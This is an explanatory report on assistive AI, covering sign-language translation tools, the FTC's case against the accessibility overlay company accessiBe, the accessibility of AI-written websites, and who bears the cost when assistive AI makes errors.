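Sign languages are full languages with their own vocabulary and grammar. *Nothing about us without us* (2025) points out that there are hundreds of them and no universal one. American Sign Language (ASL) is unrelated to British Sign Language (BSL), so a signer from New York may not understand one from London, even if both read English.

Signers use their hands, face and body at the same time. In ASL, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a shake of the head can negate the statement. A signer can also assign each person in a story a place in the air, then show who paid whom by moving the sign for "pay" from one place to the other. Software that followed only the hands would miss much of this.

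Captions therefore give many signers text in their second language. Some deaf people read English as easily as anyone, but others read it slowly or miss some of the meaning. Fast captions of a speech about taxes may be of little use to them, even if every word is correct.

In 2025, the National Association of the Deaf sued the White House for no longer providing ASL interpreters at its press briefings. The government argued that deaf people could use captions and transcripts instead. That November, Judge Amir Ali ordered the White House to provide interpreters at briefings by the president or press secretary, because leaving them out probably broke the law on disability discrimination. The order was preliminary and did not concern AI, but if text is not enough for these viewers, more accurate AI captions would not be enough either.

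### Three tasks of unequal difficulty

"AI sign language translation" can mean three things. One is sign-to-text, in which a system translates signing into written text. The system has to track fast movements of the whole upper body and then translate between two languages with different grammars. A signer who reads English well can at least check the result before sending it.

Text-to-sign systems translate written text into signing, usually shown by an animated figure called an avatar. Mistakes are harder to catch than in sign-to-text translation because the hospital or shop that pays for the avatar usually has nobody who can understand its signing, and the deaf viewer may never see the original English.

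Two-way interpreting needs live translation both into and out of sign language, and an interpreter also manages the conversation. If a patient signs something ambiguous, the interpreter can stop and ask what he meant. The British Deaf Association (2025), which represents signers in the UK, expects live two-way interpreting to be the last kind of AI translation to work. It also makes a useful distinction between recorded and live material, because someone can check a recorded translation before the public sees it, while anyone checking a live translation would have to interrupt the conversation.

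### Google's SL2T

Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) introduced the SL2T (sign-language-to-text) model on 12 August. The company trained it on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it ASL. In its experiments, training on this mixture produced better translations than training on a single language.

A smaller model on the phone tracks points on the signer's body. The phone sends only the points' coordinates to Google's servers, so it can discard the video immediately. SL2T then translates the coordinates directly into English. Many earlier systems first labelled each sign with a written word, called a gloss, and so lost much of what signers express with their faces and the space around them.

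Sending coordinates instead of video is better for privacy, but the coordinates still record how a particular person moves. With this design, translation also stops when the phone loses its connection, which could easily happen in a hospital basement.

SL2T scored 70 on the FLEURS-ASL test, higher than any previously reported result. The test's metric, BLEURT, uses a program trained on people's ratings of translations to estimate how close the system's English is in meaning to the original sentence. A score of 70 therefore does not mean that 70% of the sentences were right. The benchmark *SLU-2K* (2026) instead uses questions to evaluate whether a translation keeps the meaning, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

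Google's own examples are more informative than the score. Four of the five are good translations of fairly complicated sentences about subjects such as rugby and income tax. In the fifth, the model turned a "bird of prey" into a creature that "eats grey" because it misread "prey", which the signer had spelled quickly, letter by letter. Signers often spell out names this way, and they might well do the same with an unfamiliar medicine.

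A reader would probably notice that a translation about something eating grey is wrong, but errors in tense are easier to miss. In the rugby example, games that had "kicked off" at 10 a.m. became games that "start" at 10 a.m. If the same thing happened in a clinic, a man who used to take blood thinners could appear to be taking them now, and the English would still read naturally.

The tool reached the public with Google's Pixel 11 phones later in August. A user adds it to the phone's keyboard and signs to the front camera with one or two hands (Yuan, 2026, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*). It also works in Live Transcribe, Google's captioning app, where a deaf person can read captions of what someone says and sign a reply, which appears as text. Only the reply is in sign language, so the deaf person still has to read English.

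Deaf people worked on SL2T from the beginning. Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived the project, Deaf partners helped collect data, and Deaf users took part in the company's studies. Google and an advisory committee it set up with Deaf organisations wrote a report on the tool's likely effects. According to Now Toronto's *‘This is what AI should be used for’*, that report limits the tool to messages, searches, notes and casual conversation. Google acknowledges that the tool struggles with some regional signs, facial expressions and rapid fingerspelling.

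These limits are unusually clear for a new product, and they appear in the headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. Coverage of the tool has not always made them as clear. When Google extended it to some Samsung, Motorola and older Pixel phones on 1 December, Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter* that readers' phones could now be an "on-demand ASL interpreter". A hospital manager who had read only that article might reasonably think she could stop booking human interpreters.

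Nobody seems to have published an independent test by Deaf users yet. Android Authority's *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (2026) describes a video posted on Reddit in which the phone keeps up with someone signing. The video is encouraging, but it cannot show how often the translations are wrong, or for whom. Google's testers found signing faster and more natural than typing in English. An independent test would need to include older signers, people who sign with regional accents, and people whose English is weak, who are the least able to correct the text.

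### Signing avatars

The British Deaf Association says AI translation into BSL "appears to work effectively" in very narrow settings, such as train station displays. Stations are a good place to start because most announcements combine a few set phrases with a place, a platform and a time, so deaf signers could check the phrases in advance. The same information is usually on the departure board too, where many passengers can catch a mistake. But the association gives no figures for how many travellers understood the displays, so its view is an informed judgement rather than a test result.

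Avatars have more trouble with open-ended language. Oncins (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars*, lists facial expressions, gestures, posture and naturalness as continuing weaknesses. Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, in *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*, find that current systems often fail users because they translate grammar poorly. A stiff face might make an avatar unpleasant to watch and could also change the meaning of what it signs. Without the raised eyebrows, "Have you taken your tablets?" may look like a statement that the patient has taken them.

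The obvious way to test an avatar is to show it to deaf viewers and ask them what it signed, but researchers sometimes do much less. In *SignFLIP* (2026), which presents a model for ASL and Chinese Sign Language, two professional signers rated 15 samples from 1 to 5 for accuracy and quality of movement. The researchers also used software to translate the generated signing back into text and scored the result. This is quick, but software may be able to read signing that would baffle a person. Neither method shows that an ordinary deaf viewer would understand a notice about her housing benefit.

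Buyers need better evidence than this because they can rarely judge the signing themselves. The British Deaf Association worries that companies will sell government departments AI products that look cheap but cause expensive problems later. *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) calls for Deaf people to lead the buying of such systems, which would give the buyer someone who can understand the product's output.

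### What Deaf organisations will accept

The British Deaf Association is neither for nor against AI translation in principle. The European Union of the Deaf, which brings together national associations, takes a firmer position in a report it commissioned, *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025). Signly, a company that works in sign language translation, sponsored the report. *ASL and AI tools*, by the Gallaudet University linguists Hochgesang and Villanueva, concentrates on how developers build the systems.

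| | Accepts | Rejects or doubts | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Deaf Association | Station displays; translation of many more websites | Doubts reliability in courts and medical appointments | A deaf-led safety framework, consent from the people filmed, clear liability |
| Venade, for the European Union of the Deaf | Tools that deaf people choose to use alongside interpreters | Replacing interpreters, above all in law, health, education and emergencies | Deaf professionals lead development; users know when signing is AI-generated; complaints possible in sign language |
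| Hochgesang and Villanueva | Gives no list | Gives no list | Data from a wide range of deaf signers; deaf people involved from start to finish |

In the United States, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (Co-SET) have worked on standards for automated interpreting. The coalition aims for "functional equivalence", which means that signers should get as much from the technology as other people do (Co-SET, 2024). It grew out of a group that surveyed people who use ASL interpreters. *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* (Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting) reports that respondents emphasized the social side of interpreting almost as much as the quality of the technology, so accurate translation alone could still disappoint them.

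A deaf member of the British Deaf Association pointed out that human interpreters notice when someone is confused, adjust to a regional dialect and reassure a frightened patient. Another asked whether an AI interpreter could answer a question. A chatbot could produce an answer, but it would also have to detect when it had misunderstood, which the image description apps discussed earlier often failed to do.

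Interpreters have drawbacks too. Deaf communities are small, so a woman discussing an abortion or a debt may know the interpreter socially. The British Deaf Association reports that one deaf participant saw AI as a possible new way to protect confidentiality. For some people, greater privacy could outweigh a few mistakes, which is a good reason to leave the choice to the deaf person.

The disagreement over training data is harder to resolve. Hochgesang and Villanueva tell developers not to train on new signers or hearing interpreters, who produce much of the signing available online. Venade also rules out footage of interpreters. Google, by contrast, says training on signers of different "proficiency levels" improved its results, but it does not say how many of its 100,000 hours of training data came from deaf people who sign every day.

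Both sides may have a point. A tool trained only on fluent signers might fail a man who lost his hearing at 50 and is still learning to sign. But if most of the data comes from learners and interpreters, the tool may work best for people who sign in English word order and worst for those who depend on ASL most. Google could help settle this by publishing the tool's accuracy for each group.

### Is it better than nothing?

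Supporters of AI translation have a strong reply to all these objections, which is that most of the time there is no interpreter. The British Deaf Association, quoted by Government Communications, estimates that 87,000 deaf people in the UK use BSL. They don't generally have an interpreter booked when they buy shoes or chat to a neighbour. *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, by Tran, Ladner and Bragg, makes the same case for systems that could help when no human is available.

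Interpreters are sometimes missing because an institution has decided not to provide them. The White House, for example, did not cite a shortage of interpreters. In February 2026, the World Federation of the Deaf's *Statement on Accessibility Violations at the United Nations* (2026) protested that the UN had suspended both sign language interpreting and captions for its committee on disability rights. In such cases, "better than nothing" is a poor argument for AI translation, because the institution offering it is also the one that chose not to provide an interpreter.

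In a shop, the argument mostly holds. Suppose a deaf woman wants the same boots in a smaller size. She would otherwise type on her phone, write a note or point, but the tool lets her sign while the shop assistant reads the English translation. If the translation is wrong, he brings the wrong boots and she sends him back. She also chose to use the tool and can go back to typing at any time. The argument is weaker if he then offers her a loan to pay for the boots, because she might not discover a mistake about the interest rate for months.

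In a hospital, whether AI translation can stand in for an interpreter depends on what people are saying and how long they can wait. A man who arrives at night with chest pain should use whatever gets the message across, and an app that translates "my chest hurts" is better than gestures. But such an app is a bad way to explain the risks of an operation. Live Transcribe would caption the surgeon's words in English, which doesn't help a patient who reads little English, and SL2T might put his signed questions in the wrong tense. He may also be signing while lying down with a drip in one arm, which could make his signs harder to translate.

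A hospital that has a translation app may try less hard to find an interpreter. This is the main weakness of the argument that an app is better than nothing, which considers only what is available now, although buying the app can affect what is available later. A task force of the Maine Legislature recommended requiring medical providers to try to find an in-person interpreter when a patient asks for one, and to report regularly on these requests and their outcomes. Under such a requirement, a hospital could use an app while the patient waits but would still have to show that it had looked for an interpreter.

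There are other ways to deal with a shortage of interpreters. In London, the Jewish Deaf Association is training its BSL-using staff to interpret at hospital appointments (Cregor, 2026, *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments*). Even Signapse, which sells AI signing, tells customers that healthcare needs human interpreters and calls them "a patient safety measure". This deserves some weight because the company has a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

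**In court**, the argument that AI translation is better than nothing fails for anything that affects the outcome, because a judge can usually postpone the hearing until an interpreter is free. Delay can do harm, particularly to someone in custody, but a mistranslated answer can do more. If a witness signs that her brother pushed the other man and the system says the other man pushed her brother, the English will sound like clear testimony. A lawyer who can't read ASL has no reason to question it, and nobody can cross-examine the software about how it chose those words.

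California's courts have too few certified ASL interpreters. The Court Interpreters Advisory Panel (2026) discussed a pilot that would let courts use generalist interpreters, with guidelines and safeguards. Panel members had earlier disagreed about how fast to move, and some wanted a clear framework first. Generalist interpreters are trained people who can ask a witness to repeat herself. If a court needs safeguards before it can rely on them, it has no good reason to accept weaker safeguards for an app. A deaf visitor could still use an app to ask where the courtroom is.

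## Can an automated tool make a website accessible?

Automated tools can find many of a website's faults and repair some of them, but someone still has to check whether disabled people can use the result. For years, companies selling overlays told website owners otherwise, and in 2025 one of the most prominent agreed to pay $1 million over its advertising. The same question now arises earlier, when AI coding tools write the website.

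### One button on a page

Suppose an online shop has a button marked with a picture of a shopping basket. A screen reader works from the page's code, where a well-made button has a role ("button") and a name ("View basket"), so a blind customer hears "View basket, button." If the developer left out the name, she may hear only "button", and on a page with ten such buttons she has to press each one to find out what it does.

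After the page loads, an overlay's script tries to supply the button's missing name by guessing what the button does from clues such as its picture. The new label exists only in the customer's browser, so it disappears if the script fails to load or the shop stops paying for the overlay. A correct guess could let her finish her shopping, but a wrong label may be worse than none. The *Complaint* filed against the overlay company accessiBe by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives an example in which a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button.

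Overlays can also interfere with the user's own software. An experienced screen reader user moves around a page with keyboard commands, such as one that jumps to the next heading. If an overlay uses the same keys or changes the page while she is listening, she can lose her place. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) cites earlier studies in which overlays conflicted with screen readers and hid barriers without removing them. The paper presents a competing approach but acknowledges that overlays can bring immediate, superficial improvements.

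### What software can judge

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international technical standard, divide accessibility into criteria that a page either meets or fails. The usual target is AA, the middle of three levels. A site conforms only if everything on it meets every criterion that applies at that level, so one unusable form makes the whole site fail.

Software handles some accessibility criteria well. It can calculate the contrast between grey text and a white background from their colour codes, then darken the text. It can also detect that an image has no description, a form field has no label or a page does not state its language.

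Other criteria depend on what the content is for. A photo of a meal needs the name of the dish if it is on a restaurant's menu, but a description of the plate if the site sells crockery. On one site in the FTC's complaint, the description of a lemon-Dijon chicken dish was "cooked food on green ceramic plate", though the plate was white. A scanner that checks only whether a description exists would have passed this one.

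Scanners can catch the most obviously bad image descriptions. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group at Utah State University, scanned a million popular home pages and found that 13.4% of the images with descriptions had questionable or repetitive ones, such as a file name. The true share of poor descriptions must be higher, because the scan could not check whether a plausible description matched its image.

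Gullo (2026) estimates in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* that automated tools catch about half of accessibility issues at best, and cites a benchmark in which the best scanner found about 40%. Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as an issue. Suppose a hotel site has 29 pale captions and one booking form that nobody can submit from a keyboard. A scanner that finds only the captions has caught 97% of the faults, but only one of the two kinds of fault. A blind guest still cannot book a room.

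*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared three automated scanners with three blind testers on the same three AI-written websites. On a travel journal, the scanners flagged 25 elements, while the testers reported two, two and three problems. On a meal planner, the scanners flagged 15 elements, while the testers reported ten, seven and five problems. Anyone choosing between these two sites by their scanner results would have picked the one that gave the blind testers more trouble. The sample is tiny, however, and the scanners' most common finding overall was low contrast, which makes no difference to someone who cannot see the text.

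### The accessiBe case

accessiBe, an Israeli company with an office in New York, has sold an overlay called accessWidget since 2019. Most subscriptions were for sites of under 1,000 pages and cost $490 a year. The company told website owners that they needed to add only one line of code. This would immediately meet 30% of WCAG's requirements, through a panel for adjusting things like colours and fonts, and AI would deal with the other 70% within 48 hours. The software would then rescan the site every day and fix anything new.

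The FTC alleged that some sites running accessWidget still had serious barriers. An e-book site hid the pictures of its featured books from screen readers, so blind visitors could not know they were there. Keyboard users got stuck in a search box, or could not move from one month to the next in a reservation form. A mortgage calculator displayed a down payment of 20%, but a blind visitor heard only "text". Some sites gave screen reader users no sign that an item had been added to the basket.

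The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand. If so, the company had good reason to doubt its advertising. It disclosed some important limits only in its terms of service, blog posts and other less prominent pages. accessWidget did not fix PDFs, audio or video unless customers bought additional services. It also did not fix pages on other companies' domains unless those domains used it too. A blind diner might get through a restaurant's site and then be unable to reserve a table because the booking page was on another company's domain.

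A shop owner looking for an independent review of accessiBe could easily have found one the company had paid for. According to the FTC, accessiBe paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a favourable review in 2020 and approved it before publication. It paid $850 for another on uxplanet.org. It sometimes asked publishers not to indicate that the articles were sponsored, and it hired a marketing company to produce more such articles and push criticism down Google's search results.

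accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC announced the proposed settlement in January 2025 after a 5–0 vote, invited public comments, and approved the final order in April by 3–0, with no changes. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required accessiBe to pay $1 million. It also bars the company from claiming that an automated product can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has reliable evidence. That means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. It is hard to see how accessiBe could ever meet this requirement for "any website", since the FTC's own complaint notes that no automated tool can establish on its own whether a site meets the standard.

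The order also bars accessiBe from presenting paid reviews as independent. Before customers pay, the company must tell them that its product will not fix pages on outside domains that don't use it. Each violation can cost up to $51,744. But accessiBe can still sell overlays, and the order does not require anyone to repair a website. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a second case against an overlay company.

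### What disabled users received

The order provides for refunds to the website owners who bought or subscribed to accessWidget. Blind people who had been unable to book a table or fill in a mortgage form were not accessiBe's customers, so they were not eligible for refunds. They benefit only if the order leads companies to stop buying overlays and fix their sites, which it does not require them to do.

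The National Federation of the Blind supported the FTC's order against accessiBe. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2025) acknowledged the federation's account of how misleading accessibility advertising harms blind people. Another commenter, Accessible Web, argued that website owners who rely on an ineffective product put off buying a better one, and it wanted accessiBe to pay more. The agency replied that the order as a whole was comprehensive.

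The $1 million payment was small for a company of accessiBe's size. Roselli, in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, compares it with the company's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million, of which it was about 2%. accessiBe's home page claimed that more than 167,000 businesses trusted it. If all of them were customers and split the payment equally, each would get about $6, less than the price of a week on the $490 plan.

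### Complaints before the order

Disabled people had been objecting to overlays for years. The lawyer Lainey Feingold, who has represented blind clients since 1995, told the FTC that she had heard from "countless blind people" whom overlays had blocked from websites. They included students, librarians and employees of large companies. *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (Feingold, 2025) also names the author and lawyer Haben Girma among the people whose complaints reached the FTC before it acted.

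Roselli, an accessibility practitioner, began documenting accessiBe's claims in 2020, and his reading list shows how quickly opposition grew. NBC reported blind people's complaints in May 2021, and by the end of the year the National Federation of the Blind had banned accessiBe from its national convention. Some people also made tools and guides for blocking accessiBe's overlay, which suggests that they found it worse than no overlay at all.

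Some website owners who bought overlays to avoid lawsuits were sued anyway. In a case against the retailer Eyebobs, the accessibility specialist Karl Groves advised that relying on accessiBe alone would not give people full and equal access to a site. Gullo reports that LightHouse's settlement with the payroll company ADP specified that overlays "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility." By July 2024, accessiBe itself faced a class action.

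UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted more than 1,000 companies that were sued in 2024 while they had an overlay or similar widget on their sites, according to Feingold. Gullo says such cases made up about a quarter of that year's digital accessibility lawsuits and believes that overlays attract them. These figures show that companies with overlays can still be sued, but establishing that overlays raise the risk would also require knowing how many similar sites used them and were not sued.

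In August 2020, accessiBe's chief executive at the time answered Roselli's criticism with a video more than two hours long. AudioEye, another overlay company, sued Roselli in 2023 and had dropped the case by January 2024. Before the FTC's order, accessiBe ended its relationship with some advertising agencies in 2022 and began asking some websites in 2023 to label or remove its paid reviews. The FTC found that many of the reviews stayed online without a proper label.

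The best argument for overlays is that they are cheap and fast. accessiBe advertised that its product took 48 hours, while manual repairs could take weeks or months. A small café may never pay for manual repairs, so even a few correct labels would improve its site. But an owner who believes the whole site now complies has little reason to fix problems the overlay missed, such as those in the booking form.

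### A million home pages in 2026

WebAIM's annual scan of popular home pages found WCAG failures on 95.9% of them in 2026, according to the passage of its report quoted in *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026). The share of pages that fully met the standard was "certainly lower than 4.1%", because the scan could find only some kinds of failure. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* concludes that the web is less accessible than it was a year earlier.

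| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home pages with detectable failures | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Average errors per page | 56.8 | 51 | 56.1 |
| Average elements per page | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |

The two error measures have roughly returned to their 2024 levels. The failure rate was 97.8% in 2019, so Gullo exaggerates in calling this the loss of six years' progress. Ott suspects in *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026) that the latest change is just normal variation. A rise of 1.1 percentage points across a million pages could hardly come from random sampling, but it might come from changes in which sites make the list.

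Pages have also become more complicated. *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*, from Priority Pixels, reports a 2026 element count 14% higher than WebAIM's 2025 figure, while errors rose by 10%. Errors per element therefore fell slightly, but a blind visitor still meets more errors on each page. WebAIM also warns that extra code with no visible purpose can make this ratio look better.

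### Websites written by AI

Many practitioners blame AI for the worse results in 2026, according to Gullo. People can now describe a website to a coding tool and publish whatever it writes, which developers call vibe coding. The timing fits, but error rates were just as high in 2024, and WebAIM's figures don't separate AI-written pages from the rest. Testing websites built by these tools is more informative.

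Huq and colleagues used three coding agents and four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, to generate 30 versions each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. Their instructions described each site's features but did not ask for accessibility, because many people who build sites this way would not know to ask. Accessibility scanners then followed set routes through each site, since some faults appear only after a visitor opens a menu or fills in a form.

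None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. On average, 80 elements per site had a fault, and every site had text with too little contrast. On 58 sites, some controls had a missing or faulty name or role, such as a basket button that a blind customer hears only as "button". Yet 80 of the sites passed every test of their features. An owner who tried out such a site with a mouse would probably find nothing wrong and publish it.

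The agents' training clearly included something about accessibility. They mentioned it in 39 of the 81 runs for which the researchers could read their reasoning, but they never tested for it. Sometimes their efforts made accessibility worse. One button displayed a course website's name but had the hidden label "Go to course catalog". Someone who controls a computer by voice might read out the words on the button and get no response.

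The choice of model affected how accessible the sites were. The researchers scored each site out of 100, based on how many elements had faults and how many WCAG criteria it failed. In the main comparison, Sonnet's sites averaged 92.9 and GPT's 84.8, while more reasoning effort brought no significant improvement. Newer models are not necessarily better either. In AIMAC, a benchmark that the GAAD Foundation and the software company ServiceNow launched in 2025, 37 models write 28 types of page without any accessibility guidance, according to the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last, behind the older Gemini 2.5, with 47 unnamed links and 29 unlabelled form controls. Both Gemini models are now out of date.

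Huq and colleagues report that earlier studies found AI-written code slightly more accessible than code written by people. Human developers don't set a high standard, though, and those early tools were far from reliable. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) covers a study in which 56% of ChatGPT 3.5's code samples and 48% of Copilot's worked with a screen reader.

Agents build more accessible websites when asked to. Huq and colleagues had agents rebuild 24 of their sites with instructions for an accessibility audit, and the average score rose from 88.1 to 92.1. A second set of instructions, which included scripts for checking contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4.0%. Still, none of the rebuilt sites was fully accessible. The general audit instructions also lowered the score for working features by an average of 19 points out of 100, so an agent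 might label a form correctly but break its submit button.

In *AI Can Write Accessible Code. Can You Trust It?*, Steenhout (2026) describes similar trouble with his coding assistant, which agreed to follow his accessibility rules, explained why they mattered and then broke them. He sometimes needed eight or nine rounds of corrections. Steenhout opposes generative AI and describes only his own experience, but his account fits the results of the larger study.

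AudioEye, the overlay company that sued Roselli, has published a test in which it asked five AI coding tools to build a news site, a shop and a financial services site that met WCAG. KESQ's *Study* (2026) reports that the tools fell short of basic accessibility standards. AudioEye benefits from this conclusion because it sells software for fixing inaccessible websites, but the conclusion agrees with that of Huq and colleagues, who are mostly university researchers.

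AI can still speed up accessibility work for people who know what to check. Gullo recommends using it to draft image descriptions and form labels for a person to review. In *Accessibility in the age of AI*, written for an accessibility consultancy, Gorla (2026) adds that designers and testers can use it to catch problems during development, when repairs are usually cheaper. Huq and colleagues want coding agents to run accessibility tests by default and confirm after each repair that the site still works. An agent could then fix the pale text and name the basket button before anyone visited the shop, but someone would still need to try buying something with a screen reader.

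## Who bears the cost when an assistive AI is wrong?

Disabled users bear most of the consequences. They spend time checking the AI's answers, and if they miss a mistake, they may pay a late fee or arrive for an appointment on the wrong day. Even at the same error rate, an app's mistakes can harm one user much more than another if only one of them can check its answers at a glance.

### A simple model

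A short formula gives the expected cost of relying on one answer:

expected cost = v + p(1 − d)L

Here v is the burden of checking the answer, p is the chance that it is wrong, d is the chance that the user catches the error, and L is the loss if she doesn't. She bears v every time, even when the answer is right. She suffers L only when the answer is wrong and she misses the error, which happens with probability p(1 − d).

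Suppose an app reads out the amount due on a paper bill and gets it wrong 5% of the time. Sorting out an uncaught mistake takes two hours on the phone. A sighted man can check the app's answer by glancing at the bill, but a blind woman can either accept any answer that doesn't sound absurd or spend three minutes photographing the bill again with a second app. These numbers are invented.

| | Sighted man, glances at the bill | Blind woman, no extra check | Blind woman, second app |
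|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking (v) | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of error (p) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catching it (d) | 95% | 20% | 60% |
| Loss if missed (L) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Expected cost | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The error rate is the same in every column, but the blind woman's expected time lost is at least 12 times the sighted man's. Halving the error rate would save him about nine seconds a bill and would save her 2.4 minutes if she doesn't use the second app.

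In this example the second app isn't worth her time, because it takes three minutes to use and prevents an average loss of 2.4. Checking is worthwhile only when a missed error would lose her more than 150 minutes, so it can be sensible to check a medicine label but not a drink. Blind users describe making similar choices. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%," but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi.

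The formula leaves out answers that are accurate but incomplete. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), sighted researchers played the part of an AI and described 3D models to ten blind and low-vision people. The descriptions gave participants a general impression of each object, but not enough detail for them to say how they wanted to change it.

### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

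The best evidence that AI errors harm disabled people more comes from the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey, reported in *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026). Nineteen disability organisations helped shape the questions, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Between July and mid-October, 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally took part, of whom 1,070 were disabled and 665 were not.

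Respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) survey on AI use don't represent disabled Americans in general. The recruitment notice, *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage*, invited any adult living in the US, so the respondents selected themselves. About 72% had at least a bachelor's degree and 84% had jobs. Because the survey covered only people who used AI, it probably missed some who had given it up after a bad experience.

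Most users thought the tools were fairly accurate. Of the 622 people who used AI descriptions, 8% called them extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. For the 842 caption users, the figures were 4%, 53% and 42%. Disabled people rated descriptions higher than nondisabled people did, but rated captions lower. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people find errors easier to detect in captions than in descriptions. This is plausible for descriptions, since 290 of the 458 disabled people who used them were blind or had low vision. But the caption ratings reflect few deaf people's views, because 473 of the 527 disabled caption users could hear.

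In the survey, 64% of caption users preferred human captions, 14% preferred AI captions and 22% thought them equally good. Among disabled users, 67% preferred human captions. The Gallaudet viewers, who rated particular television clips, did not prefer human captions. The survey respondents may have been thinking of older AI captions, or of better human captions than American television provides.

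The survey had only 27 AAC users, who answered questions about their device's voice. Eight rated its quality as very good and seven as bad or very bad. Twenty-two said other people always or mostly understood it, but six said it did not represent them at all. The foundation did not ask whether device errors had harmed these users.

Hanuschock and Silverman report, by group, how users of AI-generated descriptions and captions answered when asked whether the AI had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder.

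| Tool and group | Users | Reported a harmful error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: blind or low vision | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Descriptions: sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 | 8% |
| Descriptions: nondisabled | 164 | 15 | 9% |
| Captions: deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions: hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Captions: nondisabled | 315 | 14 | 4% |

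Two of these percentages differ from the published ones. Hanuschock and Silverman print 15% for the hearing disabled caption users, but 57 of 473 is 12%. They also print 9% where 14 of 168 is 8%. The March report counted 91 disabled people harmed by descriptions and the August report counted 75, probably because the August report excluded people whose later answers showed that they didn't use the tools.

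Blind and low-vision people were more than twice as likely as nondisabled people to report a harmful description, and deaf and hard-of-hearing people were over five times as likely to report a harmful caption. The caption comparison is based on only 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share reporting a harmful caption could be anywhere from about 15% to 37%, which is still far above the 4% among nondisabled people.

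Errors that users failed to catch may explain only part of the difference. Blind and low-vision users had many more chances to run into a harmful mistake, because about half of them relied on AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. They may also use the tools for riskier tasks, as Hanuschock and Silverman point out.

About 11% of disabled respondents and 11% of nondisabled respondents described harm from mistakes by voice assistants such as Siri. The rates may be similar because most people, disabled or not, notice when an assistant plays the wrong song or calls an ex-partner. This suggests that being able to catch errors matters too.

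People reported a wide range of harms. AI captions gave one person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony and wrongly showed another person's coworker using a racial slur. A third person wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Someone who asked an AI tool how to use a tube of skin medication got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day.

One survey respondent knew at once that the AI's answer was absurd. Another avoided serious mistakes on a tax form by checking the AI's answers with a human. The survey therefore counts some near misses as harm, but it leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

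Sometimes another organisation creates the need for the AI. One blind or low-vision job applicant described an automated test with questions about images. The applicant used ChatGPT to find out what the images showed, but its descriptions kept changing, and this may have lost them the job. The applicant bore the consequences of both the company's choice of an inaccessible test and the AI's mistakes.

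### The work of checking

Verification work is the time and effort users spend checking whether an AI's output is right. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about this work in autumn 2023. All used Seeing AI, but only seven used the newer Be My AI, so some of the errors they described may now be rare. People would still have to check for errors in much the same ways.

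The quickest checks rely on touch, sound or memory. One participant could tell some canned foods apart by shaking them. Another heard an app describe a package as possibly an ice pop, but could feel that it was corn on the cob. A third asked Be My AI to describe a familiar bar and realised it had named brands the bar did not sell. The same answer would probably have sounded plausible in an unfamiliar bar, so memory is least helpful in new places, where people may most need a description.

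Comparing two apps takes longer than using one, and the answers may conflict. One person photographed a room with two apps and was unsure afterward whether an object was a clock or a hat. Copying an answer from one tool into another can also be difficult. One person Dey and colleagues interviewed could hear a chatbot's reply through a screen reader but could not find the text to copy it.

Users have to improvise some checks. A school employee asked Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, so that family members could call in an emergency. The employee then rang the number and reached the school counsellor's line instead. Without that call, the employee might not have found the mistake until an emergency. Another participant was filling in paperwork dated "10/01", which meant January 10th. Seeing AI read it as October 1st, and its answer gave no reason to doubt the date.

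Checking can take even longer for people who use languages or products that the app handles badly. Alharbi and colleagues heard from participants whose apps could not read Korean or Khmer. One participant spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery shop, and Seeing AI then failed to recognise it.

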